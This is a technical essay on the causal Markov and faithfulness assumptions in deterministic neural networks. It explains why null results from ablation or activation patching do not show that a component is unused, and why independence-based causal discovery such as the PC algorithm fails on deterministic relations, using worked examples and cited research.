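# Causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions in deterministic networks with cancelling pathways

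## The two assumptions and what they license

Causal inference is the study of how to find out what causes what from recorded data or experiments. Its standard tool is the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each thing it directly affects. To infer a graph from data, researchers usually make two assumptions. The causal Markov condition is the assumption that the graph accounts for every statistical dependence among the variables. Causal faithfulness is the assumption that the graph also accounts for every independence, so that none arises because effects happen to offset one another. Statisticians and philosophers developed these ideas mostly for noisy systems, such as genes, patients and economies. A trained neural network, by contrast, computes the same internal numbers every time it receives the same input.

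Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the insides of such networks, often infer that if removing a component changes nothing, the network does not use it. The component might be a single artificial neuron or an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) teaches newcomers a closely related rule. Its browser tool copies an internal state from one run of a language model into another. Under the rule, if the output stays the same, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere".

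The rule gets awkward quickly. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports experiments on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Switching off all 18 attention heads in one layer left the model's score at predicting the effects of gene perturbations exactly at its baseline. The paper concludes that the relevant computation seems to sit in the value and feed-forward pathway, outside the learned attention patterns. But zeroing the feed-forward output of layers 13 to 15 did not move the score either, so the same rule would strike out that part too, at least in those layers. (The paper's own name for the pattern is distributed redundancy, which is a better description than "unused".)

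*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar finding. Disabling a single unit changed the model's next-word predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of log-probability. The paper attributes this small effect to redundancy, with many units carrying the same feature. In another experiment supporting this interpretation, erasing the feature's direction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as erasing a random direction of equal size.

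A null result is a measured effect that is zero or too small to distinguish from zero. Whether it is evidence that the removed part is irrelevant depends on an assumption that the removal does not test. Stating that assumption requires some formal definitions.

### Models, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a stated function of its direct causes and possibly of noise. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write each variable as

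$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of $X_i$ and $U_i$ is its noise. The sign := marks an assignment. The left side gets its value from the right side and not the other way round.

The noise is optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill with none:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
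- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Drawing an arrow into each variable from every variable on the right side of its equation produces a directed acyclic graph, in which every link has a direction and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Meat cooked is a descendant of Gas knob, though not a direct effect of it.

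Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation and leaving the others alone. Suppose the knob and the flame are both on high, and someone forces the flame to low by other means. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same. A person can learn something about the knob by seeing a low flame, but not by forcing the flame low. We write $P(Y \mid X=x)$ for what we expect of $Y$ on seeing $X=x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ for what we expect on setting it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the difference with two genes that correlate equally well with some trait. Knocking out the gene that causes the trait changes the trait, but knocking out the other, which only shares a cause with the trait, does not.

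$X$ is defined to have a causal effect on $Y$ if there are two values $x \neq x'$ such that $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ differs from $P(Y \mid do(X=x'))$. An arrow likewise requires only that, for some setting of all the other variables, changing the parent changes the child. Gas level is therefore a parent of Flame even though changing the gas level has no effect when the igniter is off.

Something is a cause if at least one contrast in it makes a difference, so denying that it is a cause means claiming that no contrast does. Denying an arrow means claiming this at every setting of all the other variables. One removal on one input tests only a single contrast at a single setting. An experimenter who always worked with the igniter off would accurately record a null result for a real cause.

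### Reading independence off a graph

Two variables are independent when learning one tells you nothing about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third, $Z$, when this holds among cases that share the same value of $Z$:

$$P(x, y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

Three small arrangements of arrows account for how such independencies come about.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a middle one, and conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path. For example, rain wets the grass, and the grass wets your shoes. Rain and wet shoes are correlated, but if shoes can get wet only from the grass and you already know how wet the grass is, you learn nothing more about the shoes from knowing whether it rained.

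In a fork, one variable affects two others. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest that economic factors drive both. If they are the whole explanation, the association disappears among countries where those factors are the same.

A collider is a variable where two arrows on a path meet. Conditioning on a collider or one of its descendants, by contrast, opens a path that was closed before. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* illustrates this with a thought experiment from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework. A sprinkler comes on at random whatever the weather, so it is independent of rain, and both wet the grass. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it probably rained. Wet shoes, an effect of wet grass, would support the same inference almost as well.

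d-separation puts the three cases into one rule. A set of variables $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that belongs to $Z$, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants belongs to $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, then $Z$ d-separates them.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989), in *d-Separation*, review the theorem that $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$ in a graph if and only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in every probability distribution that factorises along the graph. A distribution factorises along a graph when the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. If $Z$ does not d-separate $X$ from $Y$, the theorem guarantees only that $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$ in at least one such distribution. They may still be independent given $Z$ in the distribution being studied.

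### Two converse assumptions

In its local form, the causal Markov condition is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. In words: once you know a variable's direct causes, nothing that it does not affect can tell you any more about it. Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues, in *SAT-Based Causal Discovery under Weaker Assumptions*, also give the equivalent global form, and beside it the faithfulness assumption. Write $\perp_G$ for d-separation in the graph and $\perp_P$ for independence in the distribution. Then

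$$\text{Markov:}\quad X \perp_G Y \mid Z \;\Rightarrow\; X \perp_P Y \mid Z$$

$$\text{Faithfulness:}\quad X \perp_P Y \mid Z \;\Rightarrow\; X \perp_G Y \mid Z$$

The Markov condition lets us infer that variables are independent when the graph has no path connecting them. Causal faithfulness lets us make the converse inference, from independence to the absence of a connecting path, by assuming that the only independencies in the data are those the graph implies.

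Each assumption lets a researcher infer something about the graph from the data, as Eberhardt (2013) explains in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*. By the contrapositive of the Markov condition, dependence rules out d-separation, so a researcher who finds a dependence may infer a causal connection of some kind, perhaps through a common cause. Under faithfulness, independence implies d-separation, so a researcher who finds an independence may infer that there is no connection. Evidence for a cause therefore relies on the Markov condition, while a null result is evidence against one only under faithfulness or a similar assumption.

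The Markov condition has a firmer basis than faithfulness. A structural causal model satisfies it automatically if the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent. No comparable conditions guarantee faithfulness, because it depends on what the functions are and not just on which variables enter them. Faithfulness fails when effects along two pathways cancel, and it can fail when some variables determine others exactly. Zhalama and colleagues report that researchers usually regard the Markov condition as a principle about the nature of causation, while many treat faithfulness as a methodological rule, similar to Occam's razor, that favors the graph that explains an independence by a missing connection. Such a rule is a reasonable way to choose between hypotheses when little else is known, but it is a weaker reason to believe that a particular neuron has no effect.

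### Why experiments do not escape the problem

There is an obvious reply. Removing a component is an experiment, and all this talk of independence concerns people who can only watch.

Experiments do help. An intervention severs a variable from its usual causes, so if the output changes afterwards, a hidden common cause cannot be the explanation. But the pair of assumptions comes back in interventional form. Corresponding to the Markov condition is the principle that an intervention changes nothing except the variable itself and its descendants. Corresponding to faithfulness is the requirement that it change all of its descendants. Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024), in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, state this as interventional faithfulness. Let $D$ measure the distance between two distributions and let $\varepsilon$ be a threshold. For every variable $X_i$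 that the experimenter intervenes on, and every other variable $X_j$,

$$D\big(P(X_j),\, P(X_j \mid do(X_i))\big) > \varepsilon \iff \text{there is a directed path from } X_i \text{ to } X_j$$

where $do(X_i)$ stands for whichever intervention was made on $X_i$. The idea is older. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) traces a version to Tian and Pearl in 2001, who called it influentiality.

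Read from right to left, the formula requires every route from cause to effect to show up as a change larger than $\varepsilon$. Anyone who infers "no route" from "nothing changed" assumes this. The requirement can fail in a system with three variables. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) gives an example in which $X_1$ affects $X_3$ directly with strength $\alpha_{13}$ and through $X_2$ with strength $\alpha_{12}\alpha_{23}$. When the two strengths sum to zero, an experimenter can set $X_1$ to any value and $X_3$ will not respond.

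Eberhardt gives a more disturbing case, because even experiments on several variables at once cannot resolve it. He compares two models over observed variables $x$, $y$ and $z$. In both, $x$ affects $y$ and $y$ affects $z$, an unobserved $u$ affects $x$ and $z$, and an unobserved $v$ affects $y$ and $z$. One of the models also has a direct arrow from $x$ to $z$. He chooses the probabilities so that the two models agree under passive observation and under every possible experiment on $x$, $y$ and $z$, including the one that sets $x$ and $y$ together and measures $z$. The extra arrow's influence on $z$ averages out over the unobserved variables, so detecting it requires fixing $u$ and $v$ as well.

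Someone analysing a neural network has a large advantage here because they can inspect and intervene on every activation (the value that a component computes on a given input), including any $u$ or $v$. They can easily waste this advantage by altering one component and averaging the result over a thousand inputs without holding anything else fixed. A component that raises the output on half of those inputs and lowers it equally on the rest will then have an average effect of zero.

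### Ablation, patching and two kinds of effect

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on an unrelated input. The choice of replacement matters because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, zero is an arbitrary value for the network, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. In causal terms, an ablation is an intervention that sets a variable to a particular value, so "removal" is a loose name for it.

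Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another chosen input. Lincroft and colleagues run a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris", and on a matching prompt about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". They then rerun the Colosseum prompt with one internal state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that state was sufficient to carry the difference in this context. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) distinguish noising, which puts an activation from an altered input into a run on the original, from denoising, which restores an original activation in a run on the altered input. They prove that the two estimate different quantities, so a null result from one does not imply a null result from the other.

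Both techniques raise the question of what the rest of the network may do in the meantime. The total effect of a component is the change in the output when the experimenter changes the component and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter changes the component and holds the other routes fixed. Suppose a component $A$ feeds a later component $B$, and both feed the output $Y$:

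$$B := A, \qquad Y := 3A + cB$$

Raising $A$ by one changes $Y$ by $3 + c$ if $B$ is allowed to respond, and by 3 if $B$ is held fixed. If $c = -3$, the total effect is zero but the direct effect is still 3.

An ordinary ablation recomputes everything after the ablated component, so it measures the component's total effect. (The mediation literature can use these terms differently. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the input as the cause, so their "total effect" is the effect of changing the input, and noising a component measures an "indirect effect", the part that passes through that component.) "The network does not use it" could mean that the component's total effect was zero on the inputs tried, which the experiment does support. It could also mean that no route from the component to the output carries any effect, but to conclude that, the experimenter must assume interventional faithfulness.

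Some researchers define causal unimportance in a way that avoids the gap. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls a part of a network causally unimportant on a given input if ablating it by any amount leaves the output unchanged. For fully unimportant parts, the output must also stay the same when only some of them are ablated, or all of them together. This test is much stricter than a single removal because it covers many contrasts and many settings of the other parts, but it still applies to only one input at a time.

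### The other meaning of "faithfulness"

In interpretability papers, "faithfulness" usually means circuit faithfulness, not the assumption discussed so far. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind some behaviour, and its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the whole network's behaviour on its own. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure this by ablating every component outside the circuit and subtracting the resulting output score from the intact network's score. A difference of zero means the circuit is perfectly faithful.

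Causal faithfulness is an assumption about a graph and a distribution that either holds or doesn't, whereas circuit faithfulness is a measured score. A perfect circuit score is a null result from ablating everything outside the circuit at once. It shows that the circuit suffices for the behaviour on the inputs tested. To conclude that the components outside it play no part in the intact network, a researcher has to assume causal faithfulness again, this time for all those components together.

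## Describing a network as a causal model, and whether the Markov condition holds

In most causal research, the graph is unknown. An epidemiologist, for example, has to infer it from data. But a trained neural network's code specifies which numbers feed into which, so anyone who can run the network already has a causal graph of it. They still don't know which connections matter for a particular behaviour, such as naming the right city.

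### From a forward pass to a structural causal model

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, translates a small network with two hidden layers into a causal model:

$$L_1 := g_1(X), \quad L_2 := g_2(L_1), \quad Y := g_3(L_2)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the activations of the hidden layers, and $Y$ is the output. These lines are already structural equations. The input is the only exogenous variable, meaning the only one that nothing inside the model determines. The input and any interventions together determine every activation, so probability enters only through the choice of inputs. A claim that two activations are independent therefore applies only to a stated collection of inputs, and the same activations may be dependent over another collection.

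McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, do the same for a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. At each position $t$ in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector $z_t$, known as the residual stream. Each layer $l$ adds two vectors to it, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network (MLP):

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l, \qquad a_t^l = \mathrm{Attn}(z_{\le t}^{l-1}), \qquad m_t^l = \mathrm{MLP}(z_t^{l-1})$$

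The subscript $\le t$ means that attention takes input from position $t$ and all earlier positions, while the feed-forward network takes input from position $t$ alone. The prompt is exogenous and everything else is endogenous, including the logits, which are the raw scores for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

The description so far covers a single pass through the network. When a language model writes a sentence, the program running it usually draws each token at random from the model's output distribution and appends it to the input. A causal model of the whole sentence therefore needs a copy of the graph for each step and a noise variable for each draw.

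The researcher also has to choose how detailed to make the graph. Nodes can be neurons, attention heads or entire layers. Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which variables the model includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, prove that one can eliminate every hidden layer by substitution, leaving only arrows from inputs to outputs. The reduced model still gives the network's output for every input, but it has no internal components to study.

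By convention, a structural equation leaves out any variable that makes no difference to its result, so a connection whose weight is exactly zero is not an arrow in the causal graph. A graph drawn from the wiring therefore includes every causal arrow and may include extra ones. If the causal graph satisfies the Markov condition, the graph with extra arrows does too, because adding arrows can only reduce the number of independencies that a graph implies.

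### What reachability rules out

One variable can reach another if a path along the arrows leads from the first to the second. Intervening on a variable can change only that variable and its descendants, so a variable can influence only the variables it can reach.

Describing a network as a causal model rules out some effects. In a language model of the kind McGrath and colleagues study, activations at later positions never feed into earlier ones, so nothing computed at the tenth word can affect the model's prediction after the fourth. Likewise, when they ablate one layer, any layer that is not downstream of it must keep exactly the values it had before. If any of those values change, the experiment has a bug. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) includes components upstream of the intervention as controls, since the intervention cannot reach them.

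But reachability rules out very little in practice, because almost every component in a transformer has a path to the output at its own position. If two neurons have one layer of $n$ neurons between them, $n$ paths connect them, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between layers (Mueller, 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*).

Reachability is not sufficient either. Ahmad and colleagues altered one or two neurons that carry much of a model's verdict on whether a statement is true. Across four models, they tested whether this signal affected the verdict through 81 downstream directions, each a neuron or a fixed combination of neurons. They found a reliable effect for 68. The other 13 were also reachable, but seven had effects close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. A path on the diagram is therefore poor evidence of a noticeable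 effect. The test covered only activations within the range that their prompts naturally produce, so those 13 connections may still have effects outside it.

### Four claims of irrelevance

To say that a component $X$ is irrelevant to an outcome $Y$ can mean at least four things.

1. No path in the wiring. No sequence of arrows leads from $X$ to $Y$. Anyone can check this by reading the code.
2. No effect under any intervention. On every possible input, $Y$ stays the same whatever value an experimenter gives $X$, and whatever other components the experimenter holds fixed at whatever values.
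3. No total effect under the intervention made. The experimenter set $X$ to a particular value on particular inputs, let everything downstream respond, and $Y$ did not change.
4. No statistical dependence. In recorded runs without interventions, knowing $X$ tells you nothing about $Y$.

If $p$ is the input and $W$ is any set of other components, "no effect under any intervention" means that

$$Y(p \mid do(X = x, W = w)) = Y(p \mid do(X = x', W = w))$$

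for every $p$, $x$, $x'$, $W$ and $w$.

If there is no path from one variable to another, the first has no effect on the second under any intervention. If it has no effect under any intervention, it has no total effect under the particular intervention someone made, but the converse of each implication is false.

A network can contain a path from $X$ to $Y$ even though $X$ has no effect on $Y$. Suppose a component $M$ equals $X$ clipped to lie between 0 and 1, and $Y = \max(0, M - 4)$. Both arrows are real, since moving $X$ from 0 to 1 changes $M$, and setting $M$ to 5 changes $Y$. But no value of $X$ can push $M$ above 1, so changing $X$ never changes $Y$. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, compare this kind of irrelevance with the absence of a path in a graph. They find that it obeys all the same axioms except transitivity, which is why $X$ can affect $M$ and $M$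 can affect $Y$ without $X$ affecting $Y$.

Mueller gives an example, due to the philosopher Ned Hall, in which there is no total effect but another intervention would reveal an effect. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so the boulder has no total effect on survival. But if something prevented the hiker from ducking, survival would depend heavily on the boulder.

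Statistical dependence neither implies a causal effect nor follows from one. There is no path from the tenth word's activations to the prediction after the fourth word, yet the two will usually be correlated, because the beginning of a sentence helps predict how it continues. Conversely, a component that outputs 5 on every input in a dataset is statistically independent of everything else, but replacing the 5 with a 0 may change every prediction. Inferring "no causal connection" from "no correlation" requires a separate principle, which Papineau (2025) identifies as the faithfulness condition.

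#### Averaging over inputs

An experimenter who finds no total effect may mean that $Y$ stayed the same on each input, or only that its distribution over all the inputs stayed the same. Galles and Pearl call these deterministic and probabilistic irrelevance, and find that the difference matters when combining null results.

They imagine finding that a rat's diet has no effect on tumour growth when exercise is held constant, and that exercise has no effect when diet is held constant. If these findings hold for each rat, then changing the diet alone, and letting the rat exercise as it likes, has no effect either. In that case, tumour growth in a given rat is the same for every combination of diet and exercise, so it can't matter how exercise responds to diet.

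If the findings hold only for the population, the conclusion can be completely wrong. Let every variable be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $k$ be a hidden trait that is equally likely to be either:

$$\text{exercise} := \text{diet} \times k, \qquad \text{tumour} := \text{exercise} \times k$$

When the experimenter sets both diet and exercise, each tumour value occurs in half the rats, whatever the settings, so both experiments come out null. But when the experimenter sets only the diet, the tumour value is $\text{diet} \times k^2$, which equals the diet value, so diet completely determines the outcome.

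In a neural network, the other parts of the input can act as $k$. Galles and Pearl can rule out such cases for probabilistic irrelevance only by assuming stability, which means that no irrelevance would disappear if the individual processes changed. This assumption is close to causal faithfulness. An interpretability researcher can do better by recording the effect on each input before averaging.

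Any average also depends on what it covers. In one of Asiaee's examples, the experimenter swaps each selected internal coordinate with its value from another input with probability $p$. Results for mild disturbances ($p = 0.1$) and severe ones ($p = 0.5$) are not interchangeable. The measured average also has sampling error. By the standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 runs are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the measured average of a score between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of the true average.

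#### Naming the outcome

Whether a component is irrelevant depends on the outcome being measured. Mueller discusses a circuit, found in earlier work, that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature in the fourth layer that promoted the next item in a sequence, but no arrows led into it. The researchers had kept only components that affected the model's final answer. When Mueller reran the search with the feature's activation as the outcome, it found earlier components the first search had missed, which detected particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. This is one feature in one small model, but the same thing could happen wherever a component affects an intermediate step and has little measurable effect on the final answer.

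### Why the Markov condition holds trivially

The Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. An activation's direct causes fix its value, so given those causes it is independent of every other variable. The input has no direct causes, but if it is a single node, every variable that depends on it is a descendant, so the condition does not require it to be independent of any of them.

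This proof holds for any weights and any dataset. The usual requirement that noise terms be independent does not apply, because a network with one outside source of variation has no separate noise terms that could be correlated.

Grouping neurons into larger units also preserves the Markov condition, provided that the grouped graph has no loops. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof of this. There is no such general guarantee for causal faithfulness.

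When the Markov condition fails for a neural network, the problem is in the graph used to describe it. Researchers usually draw a smaller, more readable graph instead of the full wiring diagram with the whole prompt as one node, and there are three common ways such a graph can violate the condition.

### Treating tokens as separate causes

Suppose a dataset contains only the phrases "New York" and "Los Angeles", and a researcher represents the first and second words as separate, unconnected nodes. The graph then implies that the words are independent, but in the data each word determines the other. A unit that takes input only from the second word will correlate perfectly with the first, and someone who trusts the graph will conclude that the first word affects the unit.

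Leaving out arrows between the words is not the mistake. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make the same choice for images, where a person can paint over one pixel without changing its neighbours. They assume that pixels do not cause one another but may share a hidden common cause, such as whatever the camera was pointing at. The mistake is to treat the absence of arrows as independence. (When a model generates text, even the missing arrows are wrong, since earlier words affect later ones through the model itself.)

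The simplest remedy is to make the whole input one node. Ninad and colleagues generalise this idea by making each node a vector. They require the noise to be independent between vectors but let the components of a single vector depend on one another in any way. Their examples come from climate science, where one node might hold the sea temperatures over a whole ocean. They also warn against summarising each vector by one number. If a researcher keeps only the direction in which each vector varies most, that summary will omit a strong influence that runs through a different direction. The result would look like a null result about the component, although the summary produced it.

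A researcher who needs separate input nodes can connect them with double-headed arrows, which stand for a common cause outside the model. The researcher can also generate inputs whose parts are independent, though some of the text will be unnatural. A third option is to model the dependencies explicitly, as *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) does for networks whose inputs are facts about a person. In its loan example, high expenses without high income can produce negative cash flow, so a change to expenses should carry through to cash flow before the inputs reach the network. In a case study on the US food-assistance programme SNAP, ignoring such dependencies more than doubled the median number of causes reported for a prediction, and 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious.

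That figure depends on the causal model that Strobel and colleagues gave the inputs, which they assume describes the world correctly. It also concerns which facts about an applicant led to the decision. Changing cash flow by itself is a good experiment for someone who wants to know only which inputs the network's function responds to.

### Leaving out a shared upstream variable

Suppose an early attention head encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and two later neurons both depend on that signal. A researcher draws a graph containing only the two neurons and the output. The neurons are connected in this graph only through their common effect, so the Markov condition implies that they are independent. But their activations rise and fall together on ordinary sentences because both depend on the omitted head, so the condition fails for this graph.

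Circuit diagrams are prone to this error because they deliberately omit most of the network. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability researchers should state their causal assumptions, lists "circuit completeness" among the assumptions behind activation patching. This is the assumption that the chosen components account for all causal pathways. Its example is a 2023 analysis of ten attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small, which did not state that the circuit was exhaustive.

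Normalisation is a less obvious case. Before computing its final scores, the model that McGrath and colleagues study divides the residual stream by

$$\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. Each layer's contribution to the scores is therefore its own output divided by a number that depends on every layer. If a diagram shows the layers simply adding up, $\sigma$ is missing, and the contributions will be linked in a way that the diagram cannot explain. McGrath and colleagues hold $\sigma$ at its value from the original run when they calculate these contributions. This makes each layer's effect on the scores linear, but it also excludes any influence that really does pass through $\sigma$.

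The general remedy is to add the missing variable to the graph, which is possible because we know the network's connections. If that would make the graph too large, a researcher can remove the variable by substitution and draw arrows from its causes to its effects, tracing back to the input if necessary. This works because all variation in an activation comes from the input. It would not work in a hospital study, where an unmeasured common cause usually has variation that the measured variables don't determine.

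### Including a variable and its own definition

In interpretability, a feature is a property, such as "this text is French", that researchers read off a weighted combination of neurons. The simplest case is $s = h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are neurons. A graph that includes all three as separate variables with no arrows between them violates the Markov condition, because the feature depends on the neurons by definition.

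Drawing arrows from the neurons to the feature restores the Markov condition but creates a worse problem for interpreting null results. Later layers take their input from the neurons, and the feature is only a number the researcher calculated from them, so no arrow leads out of it in this graph. Because of how the graph is drawn, setting $s$ to a new value while leaving $h_1$ and $h_2$ alone changes nothing downstream, however important the feature is.

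An experimenter can actually change the feature $s$ only by changing the neurons, and there are many ways to do so. Suppose the output is $h_1 - h_2$. Raising $s$ by 2 through $h_1$ alone raises the output by 2, doing so through $h_2$ lowers it by 2, and splitting the change equally has no effect. Ninad and colleagues discuss a medical version of the problem. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, and raising the total may help or harm the heart depending on which part goes up.

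One remedy is to replace the neurons with features, so that the graph never contains both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that changing the basis of a variable, and adjusting its function to match, gives a new causal model with the same overall behaviour. The new variables would be $s = h_1 + h_2$ and $r = h_1 - h_2$. The experimenter can then raise $s$ unambiguously by holding $r$ fixed, which splits the change equally between the two neurons. The answer still depends on the choice of $r$, so the experimenter needs to state that choice.

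A researcher who wants more features than there are neurons cannot make this exchange, because the features cannot all vary freely. The alternative is to keep two models. Asiaee describes one of the original network and one of the proposed explanation, with two maps between them. One map translates activations into the explanation's variables, and the other translates each intervention on those variables into a specific change to the network. A claim about a feature then comes with a stated procedure for changing that feature.

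None of this applies to sums that the network itself computes. The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, but later layers take their input from it, so it belongs in the graph as an ordinary variable.

### The running network

The rest of the analysis uses one small network as a test case. Its input has two parts, $x$ and $u$, which are independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The part that matters for the behaviour of interest is $x$, while $u$ stands for everything else in the input that moves the output. There are five components:

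$$A := 2x, \qquad C := -A, \qquad D := \max(0, x), \qquad E := \max(0, x), \qquad F := x$$

and the output is

$$y := A + C + \max(D, E) + \max(0, F - 2) + u$$

These are its values for both settings of $x$:

| $x$ | $A$ | $C$ | $D$ | $E$ | $F$ | $A + C$ | $\max(D, E)$ | $\max(0, F-2)$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $1 + u$ |
| $-1$ | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $u$ |

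So $y$ is 2 or 0 when $x = +1$, and 1 or −1 when $x = -1$.

The network contains a cancellation ($A$ and $C$), a redundancy ($D$ and $E$) and a threshold that $F$ never crosses on these inputs. It satisfies the Markov condition. The two parts of the input can have separate nodes because they are independent, and no shared cause is missing. Although $D$ always equals $E$, and $C$ always equals $-A$, all four are distinct variables because the network computes each in a separate component, so an experimenter can set one of a pair and leave the other alone.

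Arrows run from $x$ to $A$, $D$, $E$ and $F$, from $A$ to $C$, and from all five components and $u$ to $y$. Because every component has an arrow to $y$, the wiring alone gives no grounds for calling any of them irrelevant to the output. This is true both before and after ablating components one at a time or intervening on several together.

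## Why independence tests fail on deterministic systems

The wiring rules out none of the running network's components, so the next easiest evidence to collect is a record of the network's activations on many inputs. A researcher can test which activations are independent of each other, then use the causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions to infer which connections matter. On a deterministic system, this method fails even with unlimited data and error-free tests.

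### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns a table of recorded values into a graph. Many later methods are based on it.

1. Draw an edge without a direction between every pair of variables.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. Test the remaining pairs again given each other variable, then given each set of two others, and so on. Delete an edge as soon as some set makes its ends independent, and keep a note of that set.
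3. Find every case where two unconnected variables both connect to a third. If the set that separated the two leaves out the third, the third is a collider, so point both arrows at it.
4. Give a direction to any other edge that can point only one way without creating a loop or a new collider.

In the sprinkler example, the empty set separates the sprinkler from the rain. Because this set doesn't contain the wet grass, the arrows from the sprinkler and the rain both point to the grass.

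The deletion step depends on causal faithfulness. It permanently removes the edge between two variables if they are independent given any conditioning set tested, so a real direct cause keeps its edge only if it and its effect are dependent in every test.

The algorithm works well on an ordinary noisy chain $X \to Y \to Z$. All three variables are correlated, but $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, so the algorithm removes the edge between them. It leaves $X - Y - Z$ without arrowheads because a chain in either direction and a fork from $Y$ all imply the same independencies.

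### A chain with a deterministic link

Suppose that $Y = f(X)$ exactly, while $Z$ still has some noise. Günther, Ninad and Runge work through this case in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023). For example, let $X$ be a whole number from 1 to 4, let $Y$ be 1 if $X$ is at least 3 and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be $Y$ plus noise.

Given $Y = 1$, it makes no difference to $Z$ whether $X$ is 3 or 4. So $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, and the algorithm correctly deletes the edge between them.

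Given $X = 3$, however, $Y$ is always 1. Learning the value of $Y$ adds nothing to what $X$ already revealed, so $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$. The definition of conditional independence holds trivially:

$$P(y, z \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid x)$$

If $y = f(x)$, then $P(y \mid x) = 1$, so both sides of $P(y, z \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid x)$ equal $P(z \mid x)$. For any other $y$, both sides are zero. The algorithm therefore deletes the edge between $Y$ and $Z$ too, leaving $Z$ with no edges even though $Y$ is its direct cause.

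Both test results are true. The mistake comes from combining them according to a rule that most noisy systems obey:

$$Z \perp_P Y \mid X \ \text{ and } \ Z \perp_P X \mid Y \;\Rightarrow\; Z \perp_P \{X, Y\}$$

This rule, called intersection, holds whenever every combination of values has some chance of occurring. In the example, $X = 3$ never occurs with $Y = 0$, and the rule fails. Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that, for this kind of reason, the weaker versions of faithfulness that researchers designed for cancelling paths and similar problems also fail under determinism.

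One warning sign is that the algorithm found $Y$ and $Z$ to be dependent in its first round, but its final graph implies that they are independent. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, call such mismatches incoherences and propose counting them. A high count indicates that something went wrong, though the cause could be a violated assumption or an unlucky sample.

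Li and colleagues show the problem in real data. They took 3,000 records from the US census for 2021, with each person's age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted annual income. Adjusted income is income multiplied by a factor that was constant that year, so each income variable fixes the other. The PC algorithm connected the two incomes to each other and to nothing else. According to this graph, income has no connection with age, sex or occupation. Given income, adjusted income is constant and so independent of age, and given adjusted income, income is constant and independent of age too. Each copy removed the other's edges. (The authors' own method kept connections from the incomes to all three other variables. Nobody knows the true graph, but total separation is hard to believe.)

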